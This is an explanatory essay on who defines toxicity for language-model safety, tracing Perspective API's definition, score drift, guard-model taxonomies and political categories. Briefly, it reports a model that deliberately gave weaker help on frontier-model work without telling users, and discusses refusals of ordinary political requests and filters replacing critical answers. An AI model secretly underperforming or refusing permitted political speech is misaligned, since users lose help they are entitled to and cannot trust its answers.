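# Who decides what counts as toxic in language model safety, and how such labels can be turned against political speech

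## What toxicity labels do inside a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is abusive, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model trained on it can produce abuse even after an innocent-looking prompt. Developers try to limit this by labelling examples of text as toxic or not. The labels help determine what a model learns from, which requests it refuses and how it scores in tests. "Toxic" here means that somebody has judged the text rude, abusive or otherwise harmful, and its exact meaning depends on the definition being used.

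*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) calls the methods for controlling a model's behavior "purpose-agnostic tools" because the same methods that make a model withhold bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold historical facts or political opinions. The paper is mostly about deliberate misuse by governments and developers, but a loose definition of toxicity can also cover political speech without anyone intending it. So most disputes in this area are about who sets the definition and what stops anyone from changing it later to serve another purpose.

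In an invented example, a forum user writes, "The transport minister is a lying parasite, and every bus driver in the country should stay home until he resigns." The post insults a politician and calls for a strike.

### Four judgements under one word

Someone who asks whether a post is toxic may be asking whether it is rude, hateful, unlawful or merely unwanted in a particular place, and the answers can differ.

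*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that used or studied Google's toxicity scorer, defines toxicity as rude or unreasonable language generally, and hate speech as language that targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or race. Insulting a transport minister over their work is rude on almost any reading, but it is probably not hateful, because running a ministry is not a protected characteristic. Language can also be hateful without being rude, as in a courteous paragraph arguing that people of the minister's religion should never hold office.

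Whether the post is unlawful depends on the country. Ball and Hackemann describe China's 2023 rules for generative AI as prohibiting output that threatens social stability or harms the nation's image, and an official could plausibly apply that ban to a call for a national strike. Many other countries would allow the post.

Unsuitability is looser still, because it depends on what a product is for. A bank may not want its customer-service chatbot to discuss ministers at all, even politely. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a model that enforces whatever rules its user writes. One of the sample rules, which a reply could break without harming anyone, requires the phrase "leader in innovation" when discussing the company.

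Working definitions often combine these judgements. A scale in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) runs from 5 (polite and neutral text) to 1 (hate speech and threats), with clumsy or impolite language at 3, so it treats hate speech as an extreme form of impoliteness. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) has a model judge toxicity by a list that includes disrespect, hatred, overtly sexual content and offensive profanity. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a comment is "very toxic" if it is very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, or otherwise very likely to drive a user out of the discussion. *Toxicity in Online Platforms and AI Systems*, a survey by Khapre, Mersha and colleagues (2025), goes furthest, listing illegal content, fake news and bias among the terms that people use as synonyms for toxicity, and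 treating toxicity and harm as the same thing.

When a dataset merges different objections under the label "toxic", developers who later use it can't tell from the label alone whether a labeller objected to a slur or to the tone. A developer who wants to remove hatred may therefore also remove rudeness, which is common in what people say about governments.

Toxicity can be defined more narrowly. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) defines it for programmers' conversations by separating language aimed at people from harsh language aimed at the software. Under this definition, severe technical criticism can be non-toxic if it stays professional. An equivalent rule for politics might separate attacks on a minister's record from attacks on the minister. The invented post would still be hard to classify, since "lying" is arguably about both.

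### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers hand most of the labelling to a safety classifier, a model that scores or labels text against a harm taxonomy. The taxonomy lists and defines the categories that the developer treats as unsafe. A score is typically a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which text counts as toxic. If the post scores 0.62, it is toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but acceptable at 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 among the ad hoc thresholds in published research. They also warn against reading such a score as a measure of severity, which Google's scorer is not calibrated to measure.

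A written policy tells labellers or a classifier what to flag, and a false positive is text that the classifier flags although the policy permits it. Whether a flag is a false positive therefore depends on the policy. Flagging a post that insults an official is an error if the policy allows such insults, and it should appear in the error count. But if the policy forbids them, the flag is correct, and the error rate can be very low even when a good deal of political speech is removed.

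*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three guard models (safety classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students then said whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. These are not error rates for the web at large, because two people is a very small sample and the researchers deliberately over-sampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. The figures also don't distinguish between a classifier's mistakes and its correct application of a policy that the students would not have written.

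A topic label is a different kind of thing. It records what a text is about, such as politics or transport, and carries no verdict on whether the text is harmful. In practice the difference can get lost. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category named "Politically Sensitive" in its harm taxonomy, and the name describes a subject more than an injury. On sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that this category made up 22.8% of the model's unsafe verdicts. (They counted its intermediate label, "controversial", as unsafe.)

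### The route of one post

The post gets its first label before the model is trained. A web crawler collects the forum page, and the developer's filters either keep it in the training data or remove it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight groups, including lists of forbidden words and trained toxicity classifiers. The post would pass one widely used list, which consists of sexual vocabulary, but a classifier trained on comments labelled for rudeness might well remove it.

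The developer makes this choice, though often with a word list or classifier that somebody else built. Governments have some say through the law. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has a separate entry for removing content that is illegal under European Union law. It also says in general terms that the company filtered the data "for quality and safety", but names no harm categories or thresholds for that filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is slightly more specific. It mentions safety classifiers that reduce "harmful or sensitive content" and gives sexual material involving minors as the example, though "sensitive" could cover a great deal.

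A user has almost no chance of noticing any of this, and the person who wrote the post isn't told either. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers do not release the scripts that would let outsiders repeat the filtering, and that recent reports describe it in very general terms. Ball and Hackemann note that a model cannot produce information missing from its training data unless later training or the conversation supplies it. Losing one post makes no difference, but a rule that drops every post of its kind might leave a model with a limited idea of how angry citizens talk about their government.

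Filtering training data may not be the best way to get a civil model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an abusive forum. Models trained on more toxic data were more toxic at first, but after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those that had seen such data were less toxic than those that had not. The likely reason is that exposure gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress.

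The next labels are applied to the chatbot's answers. Suppose a user pastes the post into a chatbot and asks for help making it punchier. During training, the model produces several answers to requests like this one, and a labeller picks the one they prefer. One answer might sharpen the insult, while another declines and recommends a civil tone. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If labellers consistently prefer the civil refusal, the chatbot learns to refuse such requests.

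Labellers make the individual choices at this stage, within limits the developer sets by recruiting and instructing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the safety disclosure for that model, states that the company uses data-work platforms to find workers for preference selection and safety evaluation. Some methods replace many of the human choices with written principles that a model applies to its own drafts. A developer can rewrite these principles faster than it can collect new preferences. A state can also influence this stage. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to keep a set of prompts that their models must decline, and Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that about half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

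Users can see an open refusal, but not the reason for it. If the model instead gives an evasive answer, such as one that leaves out a requested call to strike and praises constructive dialogue, they may not realize it has refused.

Once the chatbot is in service, a guard model may check the pasted post before the chatbot answers, and the answer before the user gets it. Under the instruction template in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the guard model labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and for responses it also labels whether the chatbot refused. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a longer list of labels, with separate categories for "Abusive Curses", "Defamation" and "Social Disruption". The post could be placed in any of these categories, or in none. The same template has a slot for a policy that the user of the guard model can change at will.

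Hartmann and colleagues observe that guard models of this type let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition of toxicity, and that this may be the company that deploys the chatbot rather than the one that developed it. The deploying company can also put hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. It can change the definition or these instructions overnight, without retraining the model.

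Companies decide how much users can see at this stage. When a cybersecurity or biology classifier is triggered in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to an older model and tells the user. For programmers who connect directly, it blocks the request and states the category. Users sometimes see filtering happen, as when Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large display an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that an output filter was responsible. Usually users have less evidence, because the layers overlap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals and separate safety classifiers working together, so a user who meets a refusal can't easily tell which of them produced it.

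Labels can also act inside the model. A concept label links text, or part of the model's internal state, to a named idea such as toxicity or trade unions. Concept steering strengthens or weakens that idea while the model generates text. *SGM* (2025) looked for "toxic" neurons in models that handle both images and text, using examples that GPT-4 had sorted by Microsoft's content-severity levels. It counted medium and high severity as toxic, so Microsoft's scale helped determine which neurons were labeled toxic.

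Steering is normally the developer's decision, and a user may get no sign of it. In the clearest case so far, which did not involve toxicity, Claude Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker help with building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the safeguards, which said they would "not be visible to the user" and listed steering among the possible methods. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested within hours and that the company apologised and made the limits visible, warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Researchers could protest because Anthropic had disclosed the practice, in one paragraph of a 319-page document.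 A developer that disclosed nothing could steer a model away from calls to strike in the same way, and users would have to infer it from the answers.

Last, the developer tests the finished model, and the labels determine which responses count as good. Refusing to "make this post about the minister punchier" raises the model's score if the test lists the request as harmful, but lowers it as over-refusal if the test lists it as benign. Anthropic tests harmful and benign requests separately, so wrongly complying and wrongly refusing can at least show up as separate errors. It also tests for political even-handedness and election integrity. Scores also depend on the set-up. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through a direct connection without a system prompt. A published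 score may therefore describe a somewhat different product from the one a person is using.

Outside researchers also do some of the scoring, and for years many relied on Google's scorer, Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) treated its scores as ground truth while acknowledging its false positives on African American Vernacular English. When the same classifier filters the training data and evaluates the model, its mistakes become very hard to see. If it wrongly labels angry posts about ministers as toxic, it removes them from the training data, and the model then scores well for having learned to avoid writing them.

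## Writing the definition of toxicity

Before anyone can score text for toxicity, someone has to explicitly define what the score is supposed to measure. For most of the past decade, many language model researchers borrowed their definition from Jigsaw, a small Google unit that works on problems such as online harassment and censorship. Jigsaw opened its free scoring service, Perspective API, in 2017. It publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion".

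### Where the wording came from

The part about leaving reflects how the project began. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces it to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign that grew out of video-game culture. The staff concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves or makes them leave conversations. They also cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. So Jigsaw was concerned with people falling silent, and saw rudeness mostly as a sign of that harm.

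Much of the early material came from Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had crowd workers label more than 100,000 comments from the English Wikipedia for personal attacks. They then trained a classifier that did about as well as the combined judgement of three workers, and used it to label 63 million more comments. Jigsawused the broader idea of toxicity for Perspective's main score. It asked crowd workers to rate comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label.

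The New York Times was the other early partner. According to Perspective API's *Case Studies*, the Times could moderate comments on only about 10% of its articles and had to disable them on the rest. It gave Jigsaw 16 million comments with its moderators' decisions, and Jigsaw trained separate models on them, including one that estimates how likely a comment is to be rejected. Other news sites later used that model too. A former Times community editor told Rieder and Skop that most of the rejected comments carried a single tag, "inflammatory", and that the staff would have used more specific tags if they had known what the data would be used for. The tag doesn't show whether a moderator considered a comment abusive or thought it was about to derail a thread on, for example, tax policy.

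### From comment sections to language models

Perspective was free, quick and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It reached language models largely through one dataset, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which was built to measure how often a model produces toxic text. The researchers used Perspective because they had far too much text for people to read. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut every sentence in half. A model receives the first half and continues it 25 times, and any continuation that Perspective scores above 0.5 counts as toxic. Even when the first half was non-toxic, the five models tested produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% to 60% of the prompts.

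Gehman and colleagues adopted Jigsaw's definition unchanged and put it in a footnote. To check Perspective's scores, three of them rated 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on the web documents but 80% of the time on the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation with its scores dropped from 0.83 to 0.65. That is tolerable for a rough comparison, but it suggests that Perspective was somewhat worse at judging machine-written text, which is what the benchmark used it to score.

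Other developers adopted the test, and it was included in HELM, a public comparison of language models run from Stanford. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 90 used it to evaluate language models or filter their training data, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used its scores to study online discussion, and 18 criticised it. One author sorted the papers by hand. A language model given the same passages agreed on the type of use in about 80% of cases, so the smaller counts could shift a little with a different reader. Some of the papers used the toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech, political incivility or model safety without mentioning that Jigsaw had defined toxicity as something else.

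*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) explains why the definition is a poor fit for language models. Perspective was meant to help people moderate comments, and its definition concerns harm to a reader who might leave the discussion. Many tests of language models are instead concerned with harm to the person the text describes. Readers may also expect different things of a machine than of another commenter. Researchers who noticed these problems couldn't adjust the definition, because the service had no setting for it.

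*GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a large language model, followed the same method and gave an empty continuation a toxicity score of 0.0, noting that this could represent a chatbot "simply refusing to respond". A model that refused to answer any question about the transport minister would therefore get the lowest possible toxicity score on those questions.

### "And" in public, "or" for the labellers

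Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave. The instructions to the crowd workers instead covered any comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues read this as meaning that either condition was enough. "Otherwise" could also imply that rudeness is one way of driving people off, but workers would probably have marked a rude comment toxic on either reading. The instructions also lowered the bar from "likely" to "somewhat likely".

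Changing "and" to "or" in a definition of toxicity can greatly increase the number of comments that count as toxic. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, of which 300 are rude, 250 would drive people away, and 120 are both. The public definition requires both properties, so 120 comments are toxic. The labelling instructions require only one, so the count is 300 + 250 − 120 = 430, subtracting the overlap to avoid counting it twice. The 310 extra comments are 180 rude ones that would drive nobody away and 130 civil ones that would. The post calling the minister a "lying parasite" might well be among the 180 if the other users enjoy arguing about it. A courteous post on a subject that makes people uncomfortable could be among the 130.

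Nobody seems to have measured this gap in Perspective's real training data. Researchers who repeated the definition also worded it differently. Gehman and colleagues put a semicolon between being rude and being likely to make people leave, which fits either version. *GLaM* has "or otherwise likely", which is closer to the labellers' version than to the public one.

The same numbers help to explain F1, the usual measure of how well a classifier's flags match a set of human labels. Precision is the share of flagged comments that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

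F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low unless both are fairly high. If a classifier learns the labelling instructions perfectly, it flags all 430 comments they count as toxic. A researcher then checks it against the public definition, which counts only 120 comments as toxic. The classifier flagged all 120, so recall is 1, but precision is 120/430, or 0.28. F1 is therefore 0.44, even though the classifier made no mistakes by the instructions it learned from.

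Perspective did worse than that on real political speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues on congressional tweets that people had coded for political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, or about four errors (false flags and misses combined) for every tweet flagged correctly. Incivility isn't quite what Jigsaw set out to detect, and F1 tends to be lower when the target is rare, so the figure is weaker evidence about Perspective's accuracy on its own task. But it is a strong reason not to use the toxicity score to measure incivility in politics.

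### Whether toxic talk drives people away

The definition also contains a claim that toxic comments make people leave. Much of the evidence on social media suggests the opposite. The strongest evidence in Hartmann and colleagues' review is an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who removed toxic content from people's feeds. Those people then spent less time on the platforms and looked at less content, which implies that the toxic material had been holding their attention. Two observational studies from 2021 are consistent with this. One found that hostility towards the opposing group was the best predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter. The other found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than non-toxic ones.

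This evidence doesn't refute the women whom Jigsaw's staff met. If a thread gains 50 angry participants and loses the one person they are angry at, total activity still rises. The Pew figure is about people who keep quiet, and time spent on a platform can't show how many do. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if the same comment repels some readers and attracts others, as Hartmann and colleagues conclude. That is still a serious problem for the definition, which treats "likely to make people leave" as a fixed property of the text even though it depends on who is reading.

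The crowd workers couldn't observe whether anyone left, so they guessed from a single comment shown out of context. Their guesses depended partly on who they were, which is the subject of *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022).

Political anger fits badly into this scheme. Rieder and Skop object that "toxicity" does not distinguish between trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage. They say much the same of "civility", the word Jigsaw's partners at the Times and Wikipedia used for good conversation. A norm of civility can protect people from humiliation, but it can also require people with a real grievance to speak as politely as people who have none.

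In 2017, Engadget reported that Perspective had rated the sentence "people will die if they kill Obamacare" as highly toxic, according to a summary on H2O, a library of free legal casebooks. The sentence insults nobody, and its prediction about health policy is ordinary political argument. The classifier most likely scored it highly because of the words "die" and "kill".

Jigsaw worked on errors of this type, at least for identity. One of its stated values was "topic neutrality", the idea that people can discuss controversial subjects in good faith. Its staff listed 51 identity terms, such as "gay", and checked whether they raised a comment's score. To correct this, they added harmless Wikipedia text containing the same terms to the training data. Rieder and Skop note that the terms covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but left out markers of class. A test built on that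 list wouldn't have shown whether mentioning bus drivers or a picket line raised a score.

### The same words with different scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling anyone, and said it could not notify users of every update. Some retraining was necessary because slurs and coded language change, and Jigsaw also used it to reduce known biases. But users couldn't ask for an older version.

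Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The original scores dated from before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, a figure Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts in its table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The top quarter of the scale lost the most sentences, falling from 25,000, a number set by the dataset's design, to 5,228.

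Jigsaw's published definition had hardly changed between those dates, so a developer could have kept the same definition and the same 0.5 threshold and still found about half as many toxic prompts. The later scores may be more accurate, since fixing a model that flagged too much would also reduce the count. Outsiders couldn't tell, because they couldn't run the two versions side by side.

The change also affected which models looked safe. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text that 37 models had produced for HELM, which was then about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same text, because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and the models around it had similar scores. Rescoring also lowered the main toxicity figure for UDDIA, a detoxification method only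 months old, from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who had compared a new method's fresh scores with an older method's published ones could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's change for an improvement from the new method.

Researchers also often used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the detector or language model trained on those labels, a loop that Hartmann and colleagues describe. Gehman and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-2 extra training on text labelled non-toxic, and the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. The drop shows that the model moved towards text that Perspective scores low, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much less toxic a person would find the model's output.

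According to Hartmann and colleagues, the field's working definition of toxicity had by then shrunk to "a single system's decision threshold". Jigsaw's sentence about people leaving a discussion still appeared in the footnotes, but in practice text counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

### Definitions that depend on context

Perspective scored a sentence or short text without its surrounding context. It scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. Rauh and colleagues give an example of why context matters: "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence sounds like a threat unless one has read the first.

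*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found in controlled experiments that labellers, on average, judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the surrounding information. For example, "well done" may look worse under a report of an accident. A developer who adds context should therefore expect different comments to be flagged, and possibly more of them.

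In *Redefining Toxicity*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) go further and reject the idea that toxicity is a property of the text. They first identify problems with each existing kind of definition. A definition based on derogatory words misses "Women, back to the kitchen!", which contains none. One based on hateful ideas can catch legitimate political disagreement, and one based on dignity can wrongly count criticism of a group as an attack on its worth. A definition based on harm is so vague that it can cover delivering bad news.

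Under the replacement definition, speech is toxic if it causes stress by breaking the accepted morality and norms of the setting where it occurs. Bad news no longer counts as toxic just because it causes stress. The author's intent doesn't decide whether speech is toxic either. A joke that its author thought was charming can be toxic if the recipient finds it threatening, and an obscene message in Chinese has low toxicity if the recipient can't read Chinese.

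Nobody can measure the stress of everyone who reads a post, so Berezin and colleagues use the share of replies that are negative. They call this score PONOS, and a post counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or above. Suppose the post about the minister appears on a forum for bus drivers and 3 of its 20 replies are negative. It scores 0.15 and is not toxic. If the same post gets 14 negative replies out of 20 on a forum for the minister's supporters, it scores 0.70 and is toxic.

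To test the idea, they used about 400,000 posts from a Reddit community whose rules encourage African American Vernacular English, a dialect that toxicity classifiers often flag by mistake. They trained a language model on the community's conversations, used it to generate replies to a post, and calculated the post's PONOS score from those replies. This gave an F1 of 0.69, against 0.33 for Perspective and 0.34 for OpenAI's moderation service. The comparison favors their model, because the correct answers in the test were PONOS scores, which the other tools weren't built to predict. The result shows that a model can learn how a particular community will react, but an F1 score can't settle the dispute over whether that reaction is the right definition of toxicity.

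For political speech I would count the score's main weakness as the gap between it and the definition behind it.

The definition requires a broken norm as well as stress, but PONOS counts only disapproval, so a view can score as toxic because it is unpopular where somebody posted it. Organised opponents can exploit this. If 30 of them post hostile replies on the bus drivers' forum, the post goes from 3 negative replies out of 20 to 33 out of 50, and its score rises from 0.15 to 0.66. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want moderators to treat the score as advice, never as a trigger for removal. They also acknowledge that the score misses people who leave without replying, which is the harm that Jigsaw's definition was about.

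Another approach is to replace the single score with several. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) labels comments for six attributes: alienation, compassion, reasoning, curiosity, moral outrage and respect. The post about the minister would probably rate high on moral outrage and low on respect. A developer could then act on disrespect but not outrage, which a single toxicity score doesn't allow. But splitting the concept can also widen it. Rieder and Skop describe research involving Google on "subtle forms of toxicity" that include sarcasm, condescension and unfair generalisation. A rule against all of those would prohibit almost all political satire.

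Volunteer moderators don't seem to share a definition of toxicity. *Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises interviews that Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie conducted with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. The moderators used "toxic" to describe an exchange, a person or a whole group. One, from Mexico, associated the word with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. Several had a reliable sense of which posts would end badly but couldn't explain it, and the researchers argue that the word makes such hunches sound respectable, almost medical. A hunch may be enough in a group of a few hundred people, who can argue with the moderator, but it is a poor basis for a label that a developer will apply to billions of documents.

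### After Perspective

Perspective's record looks bad partly because so much of it is public. Jigsaw published training data, technical papers and its own bias tests, and ran a public competition to reduce a bias it had found. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, which nobody can examine as closely. They add that their review focuses on known faults and may miss places where the tool worked well. In real-world tests of hate-speech detection, Perspective performed poorly but still beat the academic models.

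Jigsaw's Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one. Rieder and Skop had asked in 2021 what would happen if Google decided to stop offering the API.

From January, researchers will therefore be unable to rescore old text when they compare a new method with an earlier one. Pozzobon and colleagues had recommended doing this every time, and it is the best remedy for drift. As a partial substitute, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets between May and August 2026, the tool's last year, and released them with the date of each query. The released scores don't cover new text.

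The available replacements for Perspective differ mainly in who writes the definition. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use after its service ends. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. The trouble with Perspective's scores began the same way. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy from the user, but users rarely track versions of their policies any better than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor and find no classifier that meets even the first two, a fixed version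 and a stated definition of what it measures.

Many website owners will probably turn to a general-purpose language model. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, already recommend this to forum owners who relied on Perspective, saying it is cheaper and more flexible. The owner then has to tell the model what to flag. The post about the minister would stay up if the owner told the model to flag "insults aimed at other members", but it would probably be removed if the instruction were to flag "rude or divisive comments".

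## Deciding whether politics belongs on the list of harms

The developer of a guard model has to write a taxonomy of harms, and many of the companies that install the model will never change that taxonomy. Developers broadly agree on including violence, sexual abuse and self-harm, but not on including politics. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covers only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to a comparison of 17 taxonomies in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026). By contrast, *SingGuard* (2026) presents a newer guard model whose default taxonomy has "politically sensitive content" as one of its eight top-level categories.

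### What the categories cover

Developers who do include politics define it in very different ways. The page for *Llama Guard 3*, one of Meta's guard models, has a category for elections. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets out the rules of its safety test in *AILuminate* (2025). *BeaverTails* (2023) is a dataset of human-labelled questions and answers for training less harmful models. Google used to offer a "civic integrity" filter to programmers building on its Gemini models. Alibaba defines Qwen3Guard's categories in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

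| Taxonomy | Category | What the definition covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Elections | "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", such as a wrong voting date | Available; Llama Guard 4 keeps it |
| MLCommons (*AILuminate*) | Hate | Demeaning people for "sensitive, personal characteristics"; political affiliation is expressly excluded | Current |
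| MLCommons (*AILuminate*) | Specialized Advice | Electoral advice without a disclaimer, whether true or false | Current, but election rules are unsettled |
| *BeaverTails* | Controversial Topics, Politics | Political or sensitive subjects that "could lead to disagreement or conflict" | Fixed dataset, still used in tests |
| Gemini API (Google) | Civic integrity | "Election-related queries" | Withdrawn |
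| Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | Politically Sensitive Topics | Deliberate, "demonstrably untrue" claims about government actions, historical events or public figures | Available |

The elections category goes back to an early MLCommons list. For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a small group drew up 13 hazards in ten weeks, after interviewing 12 experts from civil society and reviewing more than 25 taxonomies. "Elections" was one of the 13, although the first test didn't cover it. The group cited heightened risk to society as its reason for including both election misinformation and weapons of mass destruction.

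MLCommons later moved electoral questions into "Specialized Advice", alongside medical, legal and financial ones. Under the new rule, labellers check whether an answer contains advice and a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". A chatbot that gives the correct polling date without a disclaimer therefore fails, while one that gives the wrong date with a disclaimer passes this rule. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons AILuminate* summarises the rule as covering answers that could mislead voters, but labellers don't check for that.

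The wording may change again. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that takes its categories from MLCommons but leaves out elections and disinformation, because that part of the standard "remains unstable". Meta kept the older category in Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page gives it in the same words. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama Guard 3 8B* still listed the earlier model in June 2026. QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, uses the Llama Guard 3 list to score other companies' models, so Meta's wording also affects those models' safety grades.

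Google's category didn't last as long. Programmers noticed it in 2024, before Google had documented it. In the forum thread *New safety category "civic integrity"?*, one worried that it could be used against critics of a government where Google wanted to operate. Another reported triggering it by asking for help with a web form that failed to insert an image link. Google's documentation later described the category only as "Election-related queries", while a comment in the source code published by Google (2025) defined it as content that may be used to harm civic integrity. Only the first description covers a neutral question about polling hours.

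The same code marked the category as deprecated and directed programmers to a setting called "enhanced civic answers". By October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* page no longer listed civic integrity, and the remaining adjustable filters were off by default for recent models. In *"Enhanced Civic Answers" in Safety Settings?*, pcfrankplads asked what the new setting was for and noted that it seemed to be on by default. A reply linked it to election-related prompts. Google therefore seems to have taken elections off its list of harms while still giving them special treatment.

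### Names and definitions that don't match

Qwen3Guard defines "Politically Sensitive Topics" much more narrowly than the name suggests. The category covers only demonstrably false information that somebody deliberately created or spread and that risks deceiving the public or harming society. The post calling the transport minister a "lying parasite" probably doesn't qualify, because an insult and a call to strike aren't factual claims, and somebody would have to check whether the minister had lied. Qwen3Guard could still flag the post as an insult under "Unethical Acts".

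The model doesn't seem to follow this definition. In one part of the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the category accounted for more than a fifth of the model's unsafe verdicts. It is unlikely that so many were deliberate falsehoods, and a single sentence rarely shows whether its author meant to deceive. Nobody has compared the flagged sentences with the definition, so the size of the mismatch is unknown.

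Alibaba's researchers also tested the model on their own set of 1,412 Chinese political prompts, 862 of which they counted as harmful. The largest version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.89 when its "controversial" label counted as unsafe, and 0.72 when it counted as safe. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.20. Meta's taxonomy has no category for most political content, so a guard that follows it will let such prompts through, and the low score doesn't show that Llama Guard 3 is bad at its own task. The drop from 0.89 to 0.72 suggests that Qwen3Guard labels many of the prompts the researchers counted as harmful "controversial", a label they intended for content that some applications would allow.

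Other developers can keep a category's name and change its meaning. *VirbiusGuard*, by i1see1you, is a classifier built on the smallest Qwen3Guard model. It keeps the "Politically Sensitive Topics" label but applies it to any mention of politics, religion or other sensitive subjects, and blocks even neutral mentions, according to its documentation. Anyone who wants a looser rule has to relabel the training data and retrain the model. VirbiusGuard had only six downloads in the previous month, so it probably affects very few people.

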